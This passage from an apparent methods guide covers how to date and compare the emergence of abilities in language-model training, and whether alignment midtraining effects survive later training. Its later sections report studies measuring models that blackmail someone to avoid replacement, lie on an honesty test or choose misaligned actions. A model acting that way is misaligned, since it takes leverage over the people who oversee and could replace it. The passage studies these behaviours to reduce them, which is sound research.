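If switching off one component has little effect, that may only mean that other components can do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to match images to labels given earlier in the sequence. After training, it got almost every answer right, and switching off any single head in the second layer lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point at most. Yet the model was right about 98% of the time with only the strongest of those heads switched on, and did about as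 well with only the other seven.

Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one of the second-layer heads switched on. Any of the eight could learn the task alone, but the abrupt change came later than in the full model, so having several heads affected its timing.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead removed the reason for induction heads to form. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on ordinary text but gave it no training signal on the 31.7% of tokens that could be predicted by copying an earlier pair of tokens. These tokens stayed in the text, as in Marosi and Antal's chess study.

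The treated model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its loss showed no abrupt change. At the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether less training signal alone explained this, Şahin and colleagues ran an active control for the first 5,000 steps, removing the signal from an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

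| Training signal | Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 93.7% |
| Random tokens removed | 93.5% |
| Copyable tokens removed | 13.3% |

The active control makes this result convincing. Removing nearly a third of the signal at random had almost no effect, so the effect came from the choice of tokens.

The treated model could still learn from examples in other ways. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the right answer is "Cairo", which the model can't copy from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that required a new answer like this. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the treated model 19.5%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When they chose examples without the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the treated model scored 22.1%. In this version of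 the test, both models acquired the ability at about the same time.

This counts against Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The two changes had coincided partly because of how in-context learning was measured. A lot of text repeats itself, so the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens mostly reflects copying. When Şahin and colleagues calculated this difference only for tokens that the model couldn't predict by copying, the sudden rise disappeared in the ordinary model as well.

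The removal was partial, so the remaining induction heads could still have contributed. A stricter version also removed the signal where very similar tokens would have helped, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This version reduced accuracy at repeating random tokens by 89%. The resulting model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly, again with the right answer left out of the examples. The main results come from one seed per arm, although Şahin and colleagues trained two further runs with a different numerical precision and different hardware.

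The equivalent for the invented experiment is to delete the passages in which characters admit a mistake and keep the rest of each document. A second arm should lose the same amount of text at random. If the jump disappears in both arms, it didn't depend on those passages in particular. The team would have more reason to credit the passages if the jump disappeared only in the first arm.

### Copying a later component into an earlier checkpoint

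Transplantation tests whether a particular change inside the model is enough to produce the new behaviour. Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer to a prompt and the checkpoint just before it. They ran both on that prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is how much weight the head gives to each earlier token. Then, for every head, one at a time, they replaced the earlier checkpoint's pattern with the later one's and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.

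Copying the 16 most helpful attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint kept its own weights, so it could already do most of the remaining computation once its heads attended to the right tokens. No single head accounted for the difference. In the number-string task, for example, the model needed one head to attend to the previous token and another to find the token to copy.

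The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, so some of the heads could have helped on that prompt alone. To check this, they compared the top 16 heads for different prompts of the same task in the 410-million-weight models. On average, the prompts shared 23% of the heads involved, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random, so the heads were partly general and partly specific to the prompt. The result also may not carry over to a behaviour such as admitting uncertainty, because the models were small and the tasks were simple.

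A successful transplant doesn't show that a training method caused a change. These Pythia runs had no treated arm, so the attention patterns formed in ordinary training. To test a method, a team could copy attention patterns from a treated checkpoint into a control run at the same step. If the control model's answers then express uncertainty as often as the treated model's, those patterns can produce the behaviour. The team should also copy patterns from an equal number of randomly chosen heads, because any large disturbance might change the answers.

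The study should then copy the same attention heads' patterns from a later control checkpoint. If these work just as well, ordinary training produces the component too, and the method at most affected its timing. This comparison requires runs that branch from one checkpoint. In runs with different initial weights, the fifth head of a layer may do one job in one model and an unrelated job in another, so there is no matching place to put the copied pattern.

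## How can the timing of a milestone be compared between methods?

A milestone's timing varies between seeds. To test whether a method changes that timing, a team first needs a rule that dates the milestone the same way in every run.

### Defining the event

Suppose the team in the experiment on admitting uncertainty wants to know whether its method makes the habit appear sooner. It could define the milestone as the first checkpoint where the model scores at least 35% and does so again at the next one. Requiring the second checkpoint guards against a single lucky score. As with a divergence point, the team should fix this rule before it sees any curves.

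Checkpoints give only a range for when the event happened. If steps 400 and 450 are the first two in a row to qualify, the score passed 35% after step 350 and no later than step 400. Statisticians call this interval censoring. It has little effect on the comparison if both arms have checkpoints at the same steps. But if the treated runs had checkpoints every 50 steps and the control runs every 200, the recorded times would be late by about 25 and 100 steps on average. The treated runs would then seem to reach the milestone about 75 steps earlier even if the method had no effect on timing.

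Setting the milestone's level as a fraction of each run's own maximum can reverse the result. Suppose two runs each gain 5 points per 100 steps from a score of zero, but the control run stops improving at 30% and the treated run at 60%. The control run reaches half its maximum (15%) at step 300, and the treated run reaches half its maximum (30%) at step 600. The method appears to delay the milestone, although the two curves are identical up to step 600.

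A run's maximum can also change late in training, which changes the date of any earlier milestone defined relative to it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, dropped a half-of-maximum rule after it failed twice, once because of a single outlier late in a public series of checkpoints.

A model can also lose an ability after holding it for two checkpoints. This often happens in experiments on grokking, where a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers new ones correctly. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained small models to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The experiments varied Muon, an optimizer that uses an approximate calculation, normally repeated five times, to even out each update across directions.

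The version shortened to one repetition first reached 95% accuracy after 1,395 steps on average over eight seeds, compared with 1,750 steps for the normal version. But accuracy then collapsed in six of its eight runs. If the milestone is instead the step after which accuracy stays at 95% or above for the rest of training, the shortened version took 3,800 steps and the normal one still took 1,750. Teams should therefore also report how many runs are above the threshold at the last checkpoint.

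### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the final scores of runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two separate groups. In one experiment, they took a small pretrained language model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued pretraining on mixes of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds for each mix.

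When questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to 0% on the test because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, one group still scored close to 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

A strict metric could have created the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also looked at the loss on the questions, which is continuous. At 10%, the distribution of this loss across models still had more than one peak (p < 0.001), while the distribution of ordinary pretraining loss had only one.

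When runs fall into two groups, their average may not describe any of them. If 40 runs score 0% and 40 score 30%, the mean is 15%, which is far from every run's score. If the mean then rises to 22.5%, every successful run may have improved to 45%, or 20 more runs may have started to score 30%. Zhao and colleagues found that mean accuracy on a counting task fell over a range of model widths because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

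These experiments varied model size and data, not the training step, and the 80 language models shared most of their pretrained weights. But averages across runs mislead in the same way partway through training, when some runs have jumped and others haven't. So a team should report both how many runs have reached the milestone and how well those runs perform.

### Different routes to the same milestone

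In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to describe how chance makes some training runs slower than others. They trained a small model on modular addition with 40 seeds and calculated 14 statistics of its weights at every checkpoint. They then used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into states, as van der Wal and colleagues later did for Pythia.

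All 40 runs began in the same state but left it in three different ways. The table, from Hu and colleagues, gives the average time at which each group passed a fixed level of accuracy.

| Route out of the first state | Runs | Mean epoch of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1,810 |
| Common | 34 | 2,950 |
| Slow | 4 | 5,450 |

There is a 61% chance that three runs picked at random would all have taken the most common route, so a small experiment could easily miss the other two routes.

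The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when it reached the milestone. Part of that fit is expected, because a run that learns late spends longer in the states before learning. Hu and colleagues describe the analysis as relating states to timing, not forecasting it.

The training set-up also affected how much the timing varied. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, and used smaller batches, the model learned about 30 times faster and every run followed the same path. Removing similar stabilising features from an image classifier had the opposite effect, and some runs stalled for thousands of steps. Van der Wal and colleagues found that most Pythia seeds of a given size changed state at around the same step, so timing doesn't always vary as widely as it did in modular addition.

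### Forecasting a milestone

In a preprint, Howe, a single independent researcher, tried to predict when each run would learn to continue a repeated sequence, an ability that depends on induction heads. The main experiments used very small two-layer models and an artificial language. Howe dated the ability to the point where repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 nats at two checkpoints in a row.

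Across 30 seeds with identical settings, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Before it appeared, a head in the first layer began to attend to the previous token, which is a step towards forming an induction head. Howe raised an alarm when this attention passed a fixed strength. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, and the runs triggered it in almost the same order as they acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977).

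A rule based on training loss, with a threshold Howe chose in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well. But its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way. A high correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is useful.

Howe used 15 of the seeds to set a prediction interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell within it in all 15 remaining runs. The rule, fixed in advance, also worked in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

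To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms for these models. Howe then tried to make the rule fail by building a language in which attending to the previous token helps a model whether or not it can form induction heads. With this language, the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the model could not acquire the ability.

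Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in the model's copying, removed these false alarms. For 10 runs that acquired the ability, the combined rule put them in exactly the right order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. This is promising evidence for one well-understood ability, but for most behaviours researchers don't know which internal change to look for.

The misleading language suggests that a method could make the first-layer head form earlier without making the ability appear any earlier, so a team comparing methods shouldn't use an early sign in place of the milestone itself.

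Public checkpoints with one run per configuration can't test such forecasts. Howe examined five Pythia runs, and all of them acquired the ability between the checkpoints at about 1 and 2 billion tokens. A forecaster that always answered "about 2 billion" would have been right every time without using any information about the individual run. A test needs runs with the same settings but different event times, and runs that never acquire the ability, to count false alarms. Repeated seeds solve only part of this, because if their checkpoints are hundreds of steps apart, runs that acquire the ability at different times can still appear to acquire it at the same time.

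### Survival curves

Medical researchers have a standard set of methods for comparing times when some patients never have the event. They call it survival analysis, though the event doesn't have to be death. Suppose the team trains five treated and five control runs for 1,000 steps and finds these times for the 35% milestone:

| Arm | Step at which each run reached the milestone |
|---|---|
| Treated | 300, 350, 400, 500, 650 |
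| Control | 450, 600, 700, 850, not by 1,000 |

The last control run is censored. With more training, it might have reached the milestone at step 1,050, at step 5,000 or never. A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet reached the milestone at each step.

| Step | 0 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 850 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated runs still waiting (%) | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
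| Control runs still waiting (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The median time is the step at which the curve first falls to 50% or below. It is step 400 for the treated arm and step 700 for the control arm. An arm has no median time if more than half its runs never reach the milestone.

These percentages are simple counts because the only censored run lasted the full 1,000 steps. Runs that stop earlier need the Kaplan–Meier method, which D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*. Let dⱼ be the number of runs that reach the milestone at time tⱼ, and nⱼ the number still training and waiting just before it. The estimated share still waiting after step t is:

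S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), taken over all event times tⱼ up to t

Suppose the control run that reached the milestone at step 850 had instead crashed at step 650. After step 600, the curve is at 60%. At step 700, two runs are still training toward the milestone and one of them reaches it, so the curve falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 30%. Leaving out the crashed run would give 25%, and counting it as still training toward the milestone would give 40%. The Kaplan–Meier method counts the run until it crashed. The same method works for timing computer programs, and *Too much information* uses it for logic solvers because waiting for every one to finish would have taken too long.

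The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to the outcome. A random hardware fault meets this condition, but stopping runs because they look unpromising violates it. The stopped runs would probably have been slower than the ones that continued, so the curve will fall too fast. Extending only some of the runs after seeing the results can also bias the comparison.

### The cost of leaving out censored runs

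If the team leaves out the censored control run, the average time is 440 steps in the treated arm and 650 in the control arm, a difference of 210 steps. But the censored run had not reached the milestone when training stopped at 1,000 steps. Even if it had reached it just afterward, the control average would have been 720 and the difference 280. Leaving it out removes the slowest run from the slower arm, so the method looks less effective than it was.

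The restricted mean includes every run by giving censored runs the time at which training ended. It is the average number of steps, within the first 1,000, before a run reaches the milestone. Here it is 440 for the treated arm and 720 for the control arm.

Leaving out a failed run can reverse the ranking of two configurations. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained small models on modular arithmetic for up to 50,000 epochs and tested them every 200. In one configuration, nine of ten runs passed 95% accuracy, at 911 epochs on average. In another, which differed only in how strongly it scaled the model's outputs, all ten passed, at 1,240 epochs on average. The first configuration looks faster if the failed run is left out, but counting that run as 50,000 epochs gives the configuration a restricted mean of 5,820.

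That figure depends heavily on when training stopped. If the limit had been 10,000 epochs, the restricted mean would have been about 1,820. If no run in an arm reached the milestone, dividing by that arm's restricted mean is also misleading. As *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) notes, that mean is just the length of the observation period, so the ratio doesn't compare two observed times.

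### Testing the difference

The log-rank test compares the number of events in each arm with the number expected if the method made no difference. At step 300, all ten runs are waiting and five of them are treated, so the treated arm's expected share of that event is 5/10. At step 350, four of the nine waiting runs are treated, which adds 4/9 to the treated arm's expected count. At step 450, a control run reaches the milestone, but two of the seven waiting runs are treated, so the treated arm's expected count still rises by 2/7.

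Added up over all nine events, the treated arm has 2.4 expected events and 5 observed ones, and the control arm has 6.6 expected and 4 observed. With O for observed and E for expected events, D'Arrigo and colleagues give the test statistic as:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

The sum over the two arms is about 3.9 here, which gives a p-value of 0.049. The censored run contributes to the expected counts at every event even though it has no event of its own.

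This p-value comes from an approximation that works best with many events. With ten runs, the team can use a permutation test instead. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten runs as treated. Six of these labelings, including the real one, give the treated arm at least 2.6 more events than expected, so the one-sided p-value is 6/252, or 0.024. The two-sided value is twice that, 0.048. This is reasonable evidence that the method changes the timing, but it does not show precisely by how much.

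If an experiment uses several base models or algorithms, the team should shuffle the labels only within each one. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for three algorithms when comparing final success rates between optimizers. It goes through all 16,003,008 possible assignments (252 × 252 × 252).

### Earlier or more often?

A method can bring a milestone forward in runs that would have reached it anyway, or it can make more runs reach it. Either change can give a significant log-rank test. If a share p of runs would eventually reach the milestone, and S₁(t) is the survival curve for those runs alone, the curve for the whole arm is:

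S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₁(t)

The curve levels off at 1 − p. A method that only speeds up learning changes S₁, and one that only makes success more common changes p. In practice, these effects are hard to separate unless training continues well after the last event, because a run that is slow to reach the milestone looks the same as one that never will.

Comparing average times among successful runs can be misleading even when the team reports how many succeeded. Suppose five of ten control runs reach the milestone, at step 500 on average. With the method, the same five runs take just as long, and three more reach it at step 900. The average among successful runs rises from 500 to 650, even though the method didn't slow any run down.

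Hampton and colleagues found both kinds of change. They compared an ordinary model with a modified one that, among other changes, kept its internal values at a fixed overall length. Each row of the table covers 25 runs.

| Model | Passed 95% | Restricted mean (epochs) | Above 95% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 8 | 45,952 | 8 |
| Modified, one layer | 25 | 768 | 25 |
| Ordinary, two layers | 25 | 18,368 | 23 |
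| Modified, two layers | 25 | 1,608 | 20 |

With one layer, the modified model succeeded more often and much sooner. With two layers, it was faster, but slightly fewer of its runs finished above 95%. That shortfall could easily be chance, because the two models' final results fell on different sides of 95% in only five of the 25 matched pairs, and the ordinary model did better in four of those five.

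Near the limit of what a set-up can learn, chance may decide whether a run succeeds at all. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the standard deviation of grokking times across five seeds was typically 8% of the mean. It reached 18% in a configuration near that limit, where some runs may not grok within 150,000 steps. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing the number of processor threads or the kind of processor reversed the outcome for a sixth of seeds without changing the overall success rate. Matched seeds are still worth using, but one pair with different outcomes is very weak evidence about a method.

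Differences in data can also change the success rate. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), the number of successful runs out of 16 was 0, 11 and 16 at three training set sizes. Each size used a different random selection of examples, so size alone may not explain the rise.

### When is earlier better?

A method that only helps a model reach a milestone sooner may leave the finished model no better. It is still useful if the model keeps the ability and the team can stop training earlier, and it may help if training has to end at a fixed budget.

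A method may also bring a milestone forward only because it makes the model learn everything faster. In the invented experiment, the treated runs' restricted mean time to the milestone is 61% of the control runs'. The team should check how long both groups take to reach milestones unrelated to uncertainty, such as a fixed loss value on ordinary text. If the treated runs also reach those in about 61% of the steps, the method probably has no special effect on uncertainty, and a higher learning rate might have had the same effect.

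Howe's experiments show that different milestones can move together closely. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so a forecast with a fixed gap of 975 steps would have failed. But across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way from the start of training to the ability. At that ratio, an alarm at step 5,000 would predict the ability at about step 5,950. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, then tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. In all five, the ability appeared within the predicted range.

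A team can divide the time of its milestone by the time of a reference milestone in the same run. If the uncertainty milestone comes at 1.2 times the reference time in the control runs and 0.8 times in the treated runs, the method has changed the order of learning, whether or not it also changed the overall speed. The comparison works only if the method doesn't directly affect the reference milestone.

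The settings for the control runs should also be as well chosen as those for the method being tested. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with the common optimizer AdamW over five seeds. The median grokking time was 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW, a ratio of 1.54. But the AdamW setting was the fastest one that stayed stable, whereas every Muon setting tried eventually lost accuracy. In single runs with each optimizer's fastest setting, stable or not, Muon took 5,400 steps and AdamW took 6,300, a ratio of 1.17.

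## Does a difference at one stage last into the finished model?

A gap between treated and control models at the end of one training stage matters to users only if it remains in the finished model. Later training changes both groups, so the gap can shrink, grow or reverse even when that training is the same for both.

In the invented experiment on admitting uncertainty, the treated runs finished fine-tuning at 37% and the control runs at 25%. The table shows four possible outcomes if all six runs then go through the same reinforcement learning.

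| What happens in reinforcement learning | Treated (%) | Control (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treated runs lose the habit | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| The control runs acquire the habit | 39 | 37 | 2 |
| Only the control runs become more confident | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| The arms change places | 24 | 30 | −6 |

A remaining gap of 2 points between the treated and control runs can arise in two ways. The treated runs may have lost the habit, which means later training overwrote the effect, and the team could try applying the method later. Or the control runs may have acquired the habit, in which case later training produces the same habit and the team may not need the method.

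A gap can grow if the method makes a model resist later pressure, or if it affects what the model learns from later data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had trained on different documents. A test right after training on the documents might miss most of such an effect, because it appears only once fine-tuning begins.

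A difference at one stage could reverse later because reinforcement learning can only penalise answers that the model gives. A model that often misbehaves therefore gives the training more to correct than one that rarely does.

The gap can also close because both arms score near the test's limit. If safety training brings both down to 1% misbehaviour, they can't differ by much on that test, although a harder one might still show a difference.

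### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent if small differences along the way lead to lasting differences in how the model behaves. The more path-dependent training is, the more a test of an unfinished model can reveal about the finished one. For example, a developer might look for deception at an early checkpoint, while the model is still too weak to hide it well. If training is strongly path-dependent, a trait found at that checkpoint will probably last. If it is weakly path-dependent, later training may replace the parts of the model that produced the trait.

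Under strong path dependence, a modest treatment early in training can have a lasting effect. However, two developers who follow nearly the same recipe may end up with models that behave differently. Under weak path dependence, their models should be similar, but the effect of an early treatment probably won't last.

In the strongest form of path dependence, training has a few separate stable outcomes. A treatment's effect on a run then either fades almost completely or lasts because the run has moved to a different outcome. The average across runs may not describe any single run, as with milestones that only some runs reach.

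The question may have no general answer, because path dependence probably varies among training processes and traits. Induction heads form at a similar point in training in many different models, which suggests weak path dependence for that ability. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can give quite different results with different seeds, which suggests stronger path dependence in those processes. Weak path dependence is also hard to prove, because two models that agree on every test so far may still differ on untested inputs.

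The argument also conflates whether an early checkpoint predicts the end of the same run with whether one run predicts another. These two questions can have the same answer, which is yes if every run acquires a trait early and keeps it, and no if chance in the last stage decides the outcome.

A late abrupt change could also remove a trait that was stable at every earlier checkpoint. Stability through the end of midtraining is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning will do. The only direct test is to put both arms through the later stages.

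### Documents about AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave, and whether the effect lasts into the finished model. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received ordinary data, and another received data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

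On each test question, each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training, which here means supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
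|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned documents added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned documents added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. On the questions with matching documents, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Both had a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A large difference therefore lasted, but its size is hard to compare with the earlier 36-point gap because the system prompt also lowers misalignment.

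The misaligned documents had the opposite effect after post-training. The model trained on them started out 6 points worse than the ordinary model but ended up better, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A team that tested only the base models or only the finished models would have missed the reversal.

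The team also varied when the aligned documents appeared. One model received them throughout training, and another only during midtraining, the last 9%. A third received them in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic. (The paper calls this the final 1% of training, but 1 billion out of 551 billion tokens is about 0.2%.) Before post-training, the documents had larger effects when they were added later. After post-training, the model that had received them throughout made the fewest misaligned choices (13.2%), followed closely by the model that had received them at the end (15.2%).

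That is useful for developers, because they can add documents at the end without repeating pretraining. However, the comparison doesn't isolate timing, since the model trained on aligned documents throughout received about 11 times as many synthetic tokens. The 2-point difference is also too small to rank the two schedules, because each arm had one seed and the error bars show variation across eight prompt wordings, not between runs. Chance could also explain the small reversal after misaligned documents, but it is much less likely to explain a 25-point gap.

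Although the aligned documents had a lasting benefit, they did not protect against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on harmful examples.

### Reinforcement learning after midtraining

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of post-training at large developers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One run trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, one trained on the same amount of misaligned documents, and one skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

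On questions like those in the documents, the three models scored in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' experiment. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without that stage. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

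In chat, the model trained on misaligned documents usually did as well as the one trained on aligned documents, so the improvement may have come from training on any documents about AI alignment, whichever action the AI in them took. Without the run on misaligned documents, the company could have credited the improvement to the aligned documents.

OpenAI says the effects of misaligned documents tend to disappear after reasoning training. That is a reasonable summary, but if a distant test shows no gap after that training, the gap may never have existed on that test. Determining whether it disappeared or was never there requires scores on the same test from just before the reasoning stage. Scores on all but one of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning in all three runs, so the later training mattered more than the documents did.

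Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that an effect persisted. They trained models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have. In one experiment, a large set of this material cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test scenario unlike anything in the documents.

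Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains from training on constitutional documents last by following four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. The baseline had only generic fine-tuning. The second was trained on the documents before the same fine-tuning. The other two were trained on the documents, then fine-tuned on either harmlessness or questions about the model's values. Throughout reinforcement learning, the three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage on tests of harmful actions, on questions about the constitution and in a broader automated audit. The researchers conclude that combining the documents with reinforcement learning produces a better final model than either alone.

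This is good evidence that an early gain can last in a training process close to a commercial one, especially as several kinds of test gave similar results. But the reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The baseline also wasn't trained on neutral documents in place of the constitutional ones, so some of the advantage could have come from the additional training.

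The OpenAI result is consistent with this one, since the two companies used different documents, different tests and very different reinforcement learning. An effect may last when later training rewards the same behaviour and become negligible when later training is done for other purposes.

A gain from one stage can fade even when later training has the same aim. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a 20-billion-weight model lied less often on factual questions from the honesty test MASK after training on documents and demonstrations of good character, but its rate of lying returned almost to the original level after reinforcement learning based on a constitution. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda also found in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) that midtraining improved results on most but not all alignment tests, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning.

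### A gap that widened because the control changed

Cho and colleagues studied constitutional midtraining by training a version of Nemotron with 120 billion weights on an equal mix of documents about a constitution and generic text. Their control model trained only on generic text. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) later tested the released checkpoints on a blackmail scenario, sampling 400 answers per model. In the scenario, the model faces replacement and could threaten someone to prevent it. The figures before fine-tuning come from Cho and colleagues' own tests.

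| Last stage completed | Constitutional documents (%) | Control (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.5 | 37 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.5 | 45 | 12.5 |

Nutter and colleagues read these results as post-training undoing much of the improvement from midtraining. That fits the fine-tuning stage, where the treated model's blackmail rate rose from zero to 31.5%. But the rate of the control model, trained without the documents, also rose by 18 points, more than half as much. The gap between the two models therefore changed by 13.5 points, which is the measure of erosion, and some of that change could be due to the change of evaluators.

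Reinforcement learning did not reduce the benefit any further. The gap widened by 7 points because the control model's rate rose by 8 points and the treated model's by only 1. A graph of the treated model alone would show almost no change at this stage, but comparing it with the control suggests that the documents may have protected the treated model from a similar increase.

Sampling error makes even this uncertain. With 400 independent answers per model, the 95% interval for the gap is about −1 to 12 points after fine-tuning and 6 to 19 points after reinforcement learning. The interval for the widening is about −2 to 16 points, so the widening could be noise. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The firmest conclusion is that these two finished models differed, and that the treated one still blackmailed far too often to call the problem solved.

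### Adding the midtraining change back

Nutter and colleagues also used a technique called grafting, which adds the weight change from one stage of training to a later checkpoint. Let M be the weights of the treated model after midtraining and C those of the control. Let u(M) and u(C) be the changes that fine-tuning makes when it starts from each. The ordinary treated model after fine-tuning is then:

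M + u(M)

To make the graft, the researchers took the fine-tuned control and added the difference between the two midtrained models:

C + u(C) + (M − C) = M + u(C)

The ordinary treated model and the graft differ only in the fine-tuning change, so they would be identical if fine-tuning changed the weights in the same way from both starting points. But the ordinary treated model blackmailed 31.5% of the time and the graft 1.2%. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 0.2%.

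Fine-tuning must therefore have changed the weights differently when it started from the treated model, and that difference brought the blackmail back. The effect of fine-tuning depended on its starting point, which is a kind of path dependence, but here the path dependence worked against the earlier treatment. Chance differences between the two fine-tuning runs may also have contributed.

After fine-tuning, the graft averaged 98 on a set of other alignment tests, compared with 94 for the ordinary treated model and 93 for the control, so it was not simply a broken model that had lost the ability to blackmail. However, its preferences were less consistent. It scored 54 on a measure of how firmly it preferred one item to another, compared with 57 for the treated model and 62 for the control. Grafting an unrelated weight change of the same size would help to show how much of the effect came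 from the documents' content.

A smaller experiment with two seeds gave a similar pattern. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. On a 100-point scale for how strongly the trait showed, the control scored 29, the ordinary treated model 46 and the graft 72. So part of the effect lasted through post-training, but judging by the graft, the documents could produce a much larger one.

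Developers could use grafts to test midtraining documents without repeating post-training. But a graft never goes through the later stages, so it can't show whether an effect would survive them. It can also miss effects. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice in the usual way, 15% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they grafted the same training, only 0.13% were, and the rate was similar to that of usual fine-tuning only after they multiplied the weight change by about three.

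### When later examples conflict

In the studies above, the later stages differed from the treatment in many ways at once. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of later training at a time. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. Some midtraining documents described clerks who follow a charter that sets out who is qualified and whose turn it is. Others described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Control models were trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

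The team used three base models of up to 110 billion weights, with 1 million to 1 billion tokens of midtraining. After general instruction training, each model trained on 8,192 assignments. In most experiments these were ambiguous, meaning that the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. The team then tested the models on cases where the charter and the lowest price pointed to different crews. In some runs, the team replaced 164 of the ambiguous examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the motive opposed to the documents. The table gives the results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

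| Motive in the midtraining documents | Follows it after ambiguous examples (%) | Follows it after 2% conflicting examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 |
| Lowest price | 92 | 46 |

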